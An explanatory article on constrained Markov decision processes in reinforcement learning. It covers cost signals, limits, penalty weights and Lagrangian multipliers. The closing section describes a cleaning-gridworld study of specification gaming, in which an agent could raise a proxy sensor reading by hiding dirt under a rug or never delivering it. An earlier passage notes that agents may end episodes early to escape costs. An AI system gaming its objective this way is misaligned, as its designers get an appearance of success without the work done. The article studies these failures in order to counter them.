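# Constrained Markov Decision Processes: Steering Reinforcement Learning Agents with a Separate Cost Signal

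## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, earns a reward for doing its task well, and must keep a second quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. Operations researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for problems such as stock control and message networks. It is now the usual way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. For a delivery robot, the reward might count parcels delivered, and the cost might count the times the robot drives over floor it should keep off.

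### States, actions and rewards

Removing the cost and the limit leaves an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state s, which for a robot might be its position and speed. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a numerical reward r. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that this assumption loses no generality, since a designer can always expand the state to include any relevant history.

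The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is among the best, so the agent has no need to randomise, but policies that randomise become important when there is a limit to meet.

Many tasks come in episodes. An episode starts in a state that a starting distribution μ determines, and it ends when the task is over or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less:

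r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

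The environment can be random, and often the policy is too, so two episodes under the same policy can have different returns. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, J_R(π). If the designer knows P and there are few states, a computer can calculate the best policy directly. Usually nobody knows P, so the agent has to learn from the steps it takes.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A CMDP adds a second number at each step, the cost c, and a limit d on how much of it the agent may run up. The expected sum of the costs is the cost return:

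J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The whole problem is then

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the agent should find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. There can also be several costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) writes them as C₁, …, C_m with limits d₁, …, d_m, and a policy is feasible only if J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. Each cost usually stands for one kind of unsafe behaviour or one resource (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). A warehouse robot could have one cost for crossing forbidden floor and another for battery use. The limits apply separately, so using less battery does not raise the limit on crossings.

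The definition has changed little in a decade. *SGPC* (November 2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, uses it with a single cost, and *CSPO* (June 2026) uses it with m costs. Small differences between papers can still matter when comparing results. *CSPO* requires costs to be zero or positive, whereas Achiam and colleagues let them take any value; if a cost can be negative, an agent can in principle offset a violation by collecting negative costs elsewhere. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the cost its own discount factor, separate from the one for the reward. This factor matters in practice because at γ = 0.99 a violation at step 100 adds only about 0.37 of its undiscounted cost to the cost return, so a policy can look safer than it is if its violations come late.

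The inequality limits an expectation, so individual episodes may go over d as long as others stay far enough under it. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which requires the cost to stay within bounds at every step, for example when exceeding a torque limit once can ruin a motor. If every policy has a cost return above d, the problem has no solution, and the designer has to change the limit, the costs or the robot.

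The starting distribution also matters more than it does in an ordinary MDP, where one policy can be best from every starting state. With constraints, there is generally no such policy, according to Kallenberg's survey *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012), so the problem definition has to include μ. This is because all the starting states share one limit. If half of the deliveries begin at a dock where every route out incurs some cost, those deliveries use up part of the limit, and the robot has to be more careful when it starts anywhere else.

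### A delivery robot with one choice

A simple example with all of these parts is a delivery robot that chooses once per episode between a short route across forbidden floor and a long route around it.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short, across the forbidden floor | 10 | 1 |
| Long, around it | 6 | 0 |

The limit d is 0.3. With a single step there is nothing to discount, so J_R is just the average reward per delivery, and J_C is the share of deliveries that cross the forbidden floor. The limit therefore permits three crossings in ten deliveries on average. (A limit this loose might suit freshly waxed floor. It would not suit floor with people on it.)

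A robot that always takes the short route has an expected return of 10 and a cost return of 1, which is far over the limit. One that always takes the long route has an expected return of 6 and a cost return of 0, so it is feasible but leaves the whole allowance unused. The best feasible policy is a mixture of the two routes.

### How the cost reaches the learner

In software the cost is one more value that the simulator hands back after each action. Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, built on a standard interface in which the call `env.step(action)` returns five things: an observation, a reward, two flags for the end of the episode and a dictionary of extra information. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* has six, with the cost in third place, directly after the reward:

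`obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(act)`

The loop around this line keeps separate running totals for reward and cost, both undiscounted. The episode cost from such a loop is therefore a slightly different quantity from the discounted J_C of the theory, and a practitioner should check which of the two the limit refers to.

In the task that the sample code loads, the observation consists of 28 numbers from a simulated accelerometer, velocity meter, gyroscope, magnetometer and a lidar that locates a circle. The policy chooses its actions from these numbers alone, which don't include the cost, so the cost affects it only through training. After training, the robot can run without anything measuring the cost, but its operators then have no direct record of how often it breaks the rule.

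Other simulators keep the five-part interface and put the cost inside the dictionary. MetaDrive, a driving simulator, stores it under `info["cost"]`, as described in *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. This keeps the simulator compatible with ordinary reinforcement learning code, but that code will run without an error and won't use the cost unless someone adds a line to read it.

Learners for constrained problems usually add a second estimator, which predicts future cost. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward and helps judge the actor's choices. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a class that adds a cost critic to this pair. All three networks take the observation as input. The actor produces an action, the reward critic estimates future reward, and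 the cost critic estimates future cost.

### Value functions and advantages for both signals

What the critics estimate has a precise definition. The value function V_R^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows π from there. The action-value function Q_R^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

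A_R^π(s, a) = Q_R^π(s, a) − V_R^π(s)

The advantage A^π(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s. Replacing the reward with the cost in the definitions of the value, action-value and advantage functions gives V_C^π, Q_C^π and A_C^π, with one set for each cost. An action with a positive cost advantage has a higher expected cost return than the policy's average in that state, so a learner trying to reduce the cost return should make that action less likely.

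Suppose the delivery robot currently chooses between its routes by tossing a fair coin. Its expected reward at the start is V_R = 8 and its expected cost is V_C = 0.5. The short route has a reward advantage of 10 − 8 = 2 and a cost advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The long route's advantages are −2 and −0.5. If only reward mattered, the robot should take the short route more often. The cost advantages measure how much that would raise the expected cost, which is already over the limit.

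Achiam and colleagues build on an earlier identity that uses advantages to compare two policies exactly. The expected return of a new policy minus that of the old one equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. The same holds for costs. If the robot switches from choosing its route by a fair coin to taking the short route in two deliveries out of ten, its expected return changes by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2, from 8 to 6.8. Its cost return changes by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the new policy is feasible. The identity is hard to use in a long task because the agent has data from the old policy's path but not yet from the new one's.

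A cost critic adds very little when each episode has only one decision. It becomes useful when the consequences of an action come later. Suppose a junction lies three steps before the forbidden floor, and the policy crosses the floor once in half of its runs from there. The cost at the junction is 0, but with γ = 0.99 the cost value V_C is already about 0.49. A learner with a good cost critic can therefore correct the turn that leads to the violation without waiting for the violation to occur. A poor critic can mislead the learner, because an estimate that is too low makes a high-cost action look acceptable. The title of *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) refers to this kind of underestimation.

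### From operations research to deep learning

The idea of a constrained Markov decision process dates back to about 1970, when Cyrus Derman published the book on Markovian decision processes whose chapter 7 Kallenberg identifies as its origin. Kushwaha and colleagues instead credit the mathematician Eitan Altman with introducing the framework in 1999. Derman described a policy by its state-action frequencies, meaning how often, in the long run, the system is in each state and takes each action there, and he constrained those frequencies. Kallenberg illustrates why such constraints are needed with the example of minimizing a warehouse's total costs while keeping shortages below a given number.

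Derman's solution covered systems that settle into a single set of recurring states under every policy. A note from the same period, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, removed that restriction with a technique for splitting up large optimisation problems. Kallenberg and his thesis adviser Arie Hordijk then worked on the general case at Leiden, and found that in problems about long-run averages, the best policy may have to change its rule over time. With discounting, Kallenberg notes, there is always an optimal policy with one fixed rule, which suits reinforcement learning, where a trained network is normally one fixed rule.

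By the mid-1980s the formulation looked much as it does today. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) had the system earn a reward and incur a cost at every step, and maximised the average reward under a hard limit on the average cost. They were thinking of computers and communication networks, where the limit might be on how often a system crashes. They preferred averages because such systems handle so many jobs in so short a time that discounting hardly applies. They also showed that an optimal policy need be no more complicated than tossing a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies.

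Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gathered this work into a single theory and extended it to infinite state spaces. The setting was still engineering, where one controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few lost messages and high throughput, minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. Papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite the book for the definition.

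Those methods mostly assumed a known model with a manageable number of states, and neural network policies for robots fit neither assumption. Earlier work had tried to address this, including a 2007 method by Uchibe and Doya and a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues, but Achiam and colleagues judged that neither kept every policy within its limits during training. Their 2017 algorithm was the first general-purpose one guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each update, and they used it to train networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking robots. Their paper's motivating example is an industrial arm that could damage the plant or hurt someone working nearby while it learns to assemble a new product.

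## Deciding between a separate cost and a penalty in the reward

A designer can also discourage a behaviour with a fixed penalty, the common alternative to a constrained method. The designer chooses a weight w, subtracts w times the cost from the reward at every step, and gives the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

r′ = r − w·c

Putting a penalty in the reward leaves no limit to set and no cost critic to train, but the hard part is choosing the penalty's weight, w. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on teaching robots to walk, describes fixed weights as the usual practice. Engineers tune them by hand or by search before training, and often attach a large negative reward to states the robot should avoid.

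### Why the weight is hard to choose

With a penalty, the delivery robot's short route is worth 10 − w and its long route is worth 6. The robot should always take the short route if w is below 4 and never take it if w is above 4. At exactly 4 the routes tie, so every mixture of them scores 6, including mixtures far over the limit. The best feasible policy takes the short route in three deliveries out of ten and earns 7.2 on average, but no value of w makes it the only optimal policy.

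The switch at 4 comes from the difference between the two rewards, not from anything about the floor. Suppose the operator later raises the reward for the short route from 10 to 12 because customers want faster deliveries. With w = 5, the robot used to stay off the floor, but after retraining it will cross every time. A limit of 0.3 would mean the same thing before and after the change.

In a task of realistic size, nobody can work out where such switches lie, because they depend on how much reward the forbidden behaviour can earn, which the designer only learns by training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the problem as the lack of an invertible map between a safety specification and the correct trade-off parameter. The designer cannot translate a requirement such as "at most 1% of steps in lava" into a weight that can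 be checked before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn anything.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning in general. A penalty weight has no meaning by itself, because the quantities it balances usually have different units, and a value that works for one task or network may fail on the next. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty weight by bisection took seven full training runs, two to bracket the value and five to narrow the range.

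Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight can produce a safe final policy without restraining the agent during training. This is partly because the right weight can change as the agent acquires skills. Achiam and colleagues saw this in a simulated task called Ant-Circle, with a multiplier that adjusted itself. Costs stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th training iteration, when the robot learned to run. Then they spiked, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. A fixed weight would have to be high enough for a running robot from the first step, and a weight that high may keep the robot from learning to run. A separate cost does not solve this by itself because, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the constrained formulation defines which policies are acceptable but not how to stay among them while exploring.

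### Searching for weights that work

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the search gets harder as requirements accumulate. Several of them worked at the video game company Ubisoft, where a designer may want a computer-controlled character to reach a goal and also to behave in a particular way while getting there. Their character had to cross an arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty:

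R′ = R − w₁·[not looking] − w₂·[in lava] − w₃·[no energy]

A bracket equals 1 at steps where the character does what the bracket describes, and 0 otherwise. R consists of a small reward for progress and a final reward for reaching the goal. The experiments used seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Every run lasted 3 million steps, and each trained agent was evaluated over 1,000 episodes.

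| Requirements | Training runs | Feasible policies that also did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | Many |
| Looking, lava | 49 | 2 |
| Looking, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, so all seven weights met that requirement, and many also gave good navigation. Lava interferes much more, and once it was included, most pairs of weights gave a character that broke a requirement or navigated poorly. The two settings that worked were 0.1 for looking with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for looking with 1 for lava. The first weighs lava twenty times as heavily as looking and the second only four times, which would be hard to guess in advance. The search over three requirements used about a billion steps and found nothing usable.

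A careful engineer might do better than this search. Seven values across two orders of magnitude make a coarse grid, and each cell holds a single trained agent, so one unlucky run can hide a good setting. Roy and colleagues say that expert knowledge or a cleverer search can reduce the work. Their constrained agent also failed at the task when given five requirements, although it met them all, until they added a further constraint of reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. Still, the growth in the number of runs is a real obstacle, because each new requirement multiplies the runs by seven on a grid of seven values, whereas a new limit adds just one constraint to the same problem.

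Achiam and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity with only one weight. In Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. They trained it by an ordinary, unconstrained method with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50 on the cost. With a weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred massive costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Their algorithm, CPO, which computes a new weight at every update, brought the cost close to the limit. A fixed weight between 1 and 5 might have worked, but any usable range in this task is narrower than a factor of five, and a designer would have had to find it by trial.

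### Keeping the task and the safety requirement apart

Ray and colleagues make a broader argument for the separate cost, which would hold even if weights were easy to find. In safety engineering, making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm, which is already a constraint on its states and behaviour. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reductions below it. At w = 5, for example, the delivery robot gains from avoiding every crossing, although its owner is content with three in ten.

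They also expect costs to be easier to reuse than rewards. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching the robot to assemble another. This conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

The main criticism of this position is that people can get cost functions wrong just as they get rewards wrong, so a constraint would only move the alignment problem (making an agent act as its user intends) from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that dividing a specification into "do"s and "don't"s gives the learner useful structure. Constraints are therefore compatible with those techniques, but this does not make a good cost function any easier to write. A hazard the designer never thought of will be missing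 from both a penalty and a constraint.

Ramirez and colleagues also raise accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while raising a limit from 0.3 to 0.4 is visible to anyone who reads the specification. A team that uses penalties can recover some of this visibility by writing down an acceptable level in advance and measuring every trained policy against it, although the policies will still not be trained to meet that level.

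### The case for a single reward

Richard Sutton, however, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this reward hypothesis is true, a separate cost may be convenient but is never necessary.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

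- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount for that step.

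The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth is new. Together they cover many goals. However, Bowling and colleagues show with a two-step example that constrained problems can violate independence, and the delivery robot problem does too. Of the two unmixed policies, only the long route is feasible, so the designer prefers it. Now suppose that seven in ten deliveries must go the long way, and the designer chooses a route only for the other three. Sending those three the long way gives an average reward of 6, while sending them the short way gives 7.2 and stays exactly at the limit, so the designer now prefers the short route.

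The single reward may not be the problem here. A defender of the axioms could ask why the third crossing in ten carries no penalty and the fourth is intolerable, if every crossing does the same damage to the wax. If the total damage is just the sum of the damage from each crossing, a penalty for each crossing equal to its damage describes the goal better than a limit does. Ramirez and colleagues accept this for soft preferences and for stand-in measures with no clear threshold, where a hard constraint may impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. A limit is easier to justify when the number comes from somewhere else, such as a regulation or the capacity of a battery.

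A fixed penalty is also practical because it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. The two-route robot is an unusually hard case because it has no route between its two extremes. Suppose it also has a third route that crosses a corner of the forbidden floor, with a reward of 8 and an expected cost of 0.25. Any penalty weight between about 2.7 and 8 makes this route the best one, and it stays within the cost limit. The optimal constrained policy occasionally takes the short route instead and earns 8.13, less than 2% more. Many real agents have plenty of intermediate behaviours, such as driving a little slower or leaving a slightly wider gap, and with luck a few trial runs will find a weight that selects a suitable one.

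The hypothesis is little help to a designer trying to find that weight. Roy and colleagues point out that a reward expressing the goal may exist without having a simple form, so they see no reason to treat the hypothesis as a restrictive design principle.

### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that depend on a policy's state-action frequencies, including constrained problems. It proves that for some of these goals, no reward that stays the same over time has the same optimal policies as the goal. This is because some goals have only randomised optimal policies, while an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic one. The paper's example is the goal of spreading visits as evenly as possible. The two-route robot is another, since its best feasible policy has to randomise between the routes.

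The paper's title is still fair, because Zahavy and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by letting the reward change during training. In each round, one algorithm sets the reward and another finds a good policy for it. The average of these policies approaches the optimum. For the delivery robot, the weight would move back and forth around 4. The robot would take the short route in some rounds and the long route in others, and over many rounds the short route's share would approach three in ten. At any given moment, a constrained learner of this kind is still doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty, but nobody has to fix the weight in advance.

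Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a stricter conclusion because they require the reward to rank all policies in the designer's order, not just to put the right one first. They reason that training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that one fixed reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking orders policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another does not produce such a ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

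The delivery robot example shows why. The designer prefers policies with a larger share of crossings as the share rises from 0 to 0.3, but finds any policy above 0.3 unacceptable. With a penalised reward, increasing the share always makes the policy better, always makes it worse, or never makes a difference.

Skalse and Abate agree that if the reward only has to rank the right policy highest, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy whose rule doesn't change over time. For most projects, finding that reward is therefore a more pressing problem than the theoretical limits. A reward can express the goal of always driving around the wax, for example, but in a large task the robot's designer still has to find the right penalty weight.

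### Fixed and self-adjusting weights since 2025

When the designer sets a limit, the training procedure usually finds the weight by raising a multiplier when costs exceed the limit and lowering it when they are below it. The designer then has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size instead. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page warns that if either is large, the agent may earn little reward, and if neither is, it may violate the constraint. Switching to a limit only saves work if these numbers are easier to choose than w.

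Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with a multiplier on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, using each first as a fixed weight and then as the multiplier's step size. No fixed weight produced a probability of 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 values reached the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to reach the right level in time. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight, though they note that a finer sweep might well have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time here and under 2% in a larger experiment. The advantage may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because an agent's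 estimates of its own costs are usually much noisier.

Multiplier methods have done less well in recent work with agents. In the *CSPO* experiments, a starting multiplier of 0.1 was enough to make the agent overcautious early on, so it earned lower returns and left part of its cost allowance unused, although *CSPO* recovered from bad starting values more reliably than a standard multiplier method did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillations and frequent violations of existing multiplier methods to parameter sensitivity and delayed reactions. They report that their replacement cut violations by up to 74%. That figure compares different ways of adapting the weight, so it is better evidence about the weakness of the older ones than about fixed penalties. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025),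 in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the multiplier's value as crucial to how well these methods work.

Direct comparisons of fixed and adaptive weights are rarer. An early one, *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), found fewer and smaller violations with a learned multiplier than with either small or large fixed weights. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which both versions use the same observations, networks and amount of stored experience, and differ only in how the weights are set. For the fixed version, the researchers tried four settings of five weights, each for 250 episodes with a single random seed, and kept the best. This is a much smaller search than the 343 runs of Roy and colleagues. A comparison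 like this partly measures how much effort went into tuning the fixed weights.

Some evidence also favours keeping the penalty weight fixed. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) studies a related problem, finding good inputs to a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. On a 200-dimensional test function and a 60-dimensional route-planning task for a rover, a fixed weight performed at least as well as an adaptive one. The paper's explanation is that early estimates of a solution's feasibility are noisy, and an adaptive weight reacts to the noise. The same could easily happen with an agent whose first few episodes give a poor estimate of its true cost return.

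The best argument for the multiplier is that a poor step size can spoil a run but does not change the limit the designer asked for. With a fixed weight, a poor choice can change the problem itself, so that even a good algorithm finds the best solution to a different problem.

### When to choose which

A fixed penalty is a sensible first choice when the cost represents a preference, such as smoother motion, and doesn't have to stay below a particular level. It also suits a project with a single penalty and simulated training that takes little compute, because the designer can find out in about six runs whether a usable range of weights exists. The designer should still decide on an acceptable cost return before the first run and measure the actual cost return after each one.

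A separate cost with a limit is the better choice when the required level comes from outside the project or when there are several requirements to meet at once. The added complexity is also justified when each run takes days, or when the reward is likely to change later, since weights tuned for the old reward would no longer apply. The multiplier can also help diagnose an impossible requirement. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint, whereas after a failed search over fixed weights, an untried weight might still have worked.

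Neither option is suitable when a single violation would be unacceptable, because a penalty lets the agent trade violations for reward and a limit on the expected cost permits some violations. If the forbidden set has structure the designer can exploit, Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing the requirement directly, so it holds at every step of training.

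## Writing the cost function and setting its limit

A requirement usually begins as a sentence, such as "the robot should hardly ever drive on the waxed floor". Before training, a designer has to turn it into a cost that a program can compute at every step, and replace "hardly ever" with a numerical limit. The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 at a step where the behaviour named in the requirement occurs and 0 otherwise.

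Indicator costs are the default in Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. A robot incurs a cost of 1 for entering a hazardous circle on the ground, touching a fragile vase or pressing the wrong button. The simulator reports a cost for each kind of unsafe object and a combined cost, which can be either their sum or a single indicator of whether anything went wrong. Under the single indicator, a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazardous circle incurs 1 instead of 2. An indicator also assigns the same cost to a light touch and a full-speed collision, so a designer who cares about the difference needs a separate cost, with its own limit, for hard collisions. Safety Gym supplies the costs, but Ray and colleagues leave the limits to the system's designer.

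### From a rate to a limit

Limits on arbitrary costs are hard to guess. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers first trained an agent without constraints to find the typical range of costs, then chose their limits. Indicator costs make this extra phase unnecessary because their cost return is a probability multiplied by a known constant.

To see why, let p_t be the probability that the behaviour occurs at step t. The expected value of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1, so the cost return is

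J_C(π) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

Let Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … be the sum of the discount weights over the same steps. Multiplying and dividing by Z gives

J_C(π) = Z · (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …) / Z = Z · p

The weights γᵗ/Z add up to 1, so p is a weighted average of the p_t. It is the probability that the agent shows the behaviour at a randomly picked step, with earlier steps more likely to be picked. A designer who wants this probability to be at most ρ should therefore set the limit to d = Z · ρ.

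| Setting | Z | Limit d for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99, unbounded horizon | 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 | 1 |
| Discount 0.99, 500 steps | 99.3 | 0.99 |
| No discount, 500 steps | 500 | 5 |

Confusing the discounted and undiscounted settings changes the requirement without causing an error message. A limit of 5, calculated for undiscounted episodes of 500 steps, permits a rate of 5% if the algorithm applies it to the discounted cost return. A limit of 1, calculated for the discounted return, permits only 0.2% if the algorithm applies it to the undiscounted total.

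Even with the right Z, a discounted rate can differ a lot from the actual share of steps that incur a cost. Suppose a game character stands in lava for only the last 200 steps of a 500-step episode. That is 40% of the steps, but the rate weighted by a discount of 0.99 is about 4%. Roy and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the limit with the plain average of the cost over a batch of steps, so that every step counts equally. If 130 of 10,000 steps are in lava, the rate is 1.3% and the character is over a 1% limit. They discount the cost only when training its critic, for numerical stability. The plain average is also easier to use when episodes differ in length, because an undiscounted total then has no single Z.

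A violation rate doesn't show how the violations are spread across episodes. An agent that spends five steps of every 500-step episode in lava has a rate of 1%, and so does an agent that spends one episode in a hundred entirely in lava. If that difference matters, the designer needs a limit on each episode or a limit of zero, and both require other methods.

### Requiring a behaviour instead of forbidding it

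Inverting the indicator lets a cost limit require a behavior instead of restricting it. For example, a character might have to look at a marker at least 90% of the time. If I is the indicator for looking, the cost is 1 − I, and its cost return is Z minus the cost return of I. Keeping this return at or below 0.1 · Z keeps the looking rate at or above 90%. In an undiscounted 500-step episode, the limit is 50 steps of looking elsewhere.

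Bonuses and penalties both affect how long episodes last, so flipping the sign to give the character a bonus for looking at the marker can change more than where it looks. Suppose an episode ends when the character reaches a goal worth 10, falls into a pit, or has taken 500 steps. With a bonus of 1 for every step spent looking at the marker, the character can earn 500 by standing still and staring at it, far more than the goal is worth, so it has a strong incentive never to finish. If there is instead a penalty of 1 for every step spent looking elsewhere, a character that hasn't yet learned to find the marker can lose 500 by carrying on but almost nothing by jumping straight into the pit.

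With inverted indicators, every requirement is a cost with the same sign, so a designer can switch between "avoid" and "do" without giving the agent a new reason to stall. Roy and colleagues say this leaves the agent's termination tendencies unaffected, which is a little too strong. A Lagrangian method still subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at each step, so while the multiplier is high, the agent can avoid further cost by ending the episode. Measuring the cost as a rate at least stops short episodes from looking compliant, because a character that jumps into the pit after ten steps without looking at the marker has still broken the rule 100% of the time.

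### When nobody knows the right limit

Some behaviours take more than one step to recognise, and some have no obvious acceptable rate. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both problems in 3D video games, where trained agents tend to shake from side to side or spin on the spot, which unsettles human players. No single action counts as shaking, so the shaking cost is the number of times the direction reverses in the last eight horizontal actions, divided by seven, the most reversals possible. Spinning costs 1 for each complete turn.

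In a game about collecting bananas, the agent needs some shaking to search efficiently, and it takes experiments to find out how much. Ho and colleagues therefore exchanged the roles of reward and cost:

minimise J_C(π) over all policies π, subject to J_R(π) ≥ V.

One suggestion is to set the threshold V to 80% of the best return that an unconstrained agent achieves. This works well when less of the behaviour is always better and the designer knows how much performance to give up for it. It's unsuitable for a safety requirement because it doesn't limit the cost. It also requires training an unconstrained agent first, which indicator costs avoid.

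In the banana game, the two versions of their method shook much less than the unconstrained agent, hardly spun at all, and scored only slightly worse. An agent with a fixed weight of 1 on the sum of both costs had the lowest score. It almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training it was spinning about as much as the unconstrained agent, because the shaking cost dominated the sum. Separate limits would have prevented the shaking cost from obscuring the spinning cost. Ho and colleagues also recorded 80 games by eight people, and one of their two versions shook about as much as these players did. A designer without a limit in mind could take a similar measurement and start with the human rate as the limit.

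In another of their games, the cost covers too much. The agent has to find a hidden platform, which is hard to do without turning and looking around. Whenever its score rose, the weight on the cost rose too, which discouraged searching, and the score fell again. Changing the limit can't solve this, because the cost counts behaviour that the task needs. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a better definition of the cost could.

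### Costs that miss the behaviour

A cost that covers too little is more dangerous, because the agent can stay within its limit and still do harm. This risk is the core of the previous section's objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that costs can be learned from human data (as developers do when they build cost models for text from people's ratings) and should carry over between tasks.

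The objection is easiest to check in an environment small enough to list every possible failure. Osei (2026) built one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. ("Specification gaming" means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted.) A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or cover a dirty cell with a rug.

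A cheap sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The robot trains on a proxy reward, which is the change in this count. It never receives the true reward, which is the number of units delivered to the bin, at most four.

The robot can raise the reading without delivering anything in two ways, and Osei gives each its own cost:

- Covering dirt costs 1 at the step when it happens.
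- Picking dirt up and never delivering it costs 1 at the last step of the episode, if the robot is still carrying dirt.

Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered everything reached a sensor reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, while the honest one reached 23.9 with an average of 3.6 deliveries. The readings are nearly the same, although covering takes far less work.

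Osei then trained two agents on one fixed layout with 40-step episodes. Both were deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each action. Both received small bonuses for moving towards dirt or the bin, in a form that provably doesn't change which policy is best. For the second agent, Osei also subtracted twice the cost from the reward.

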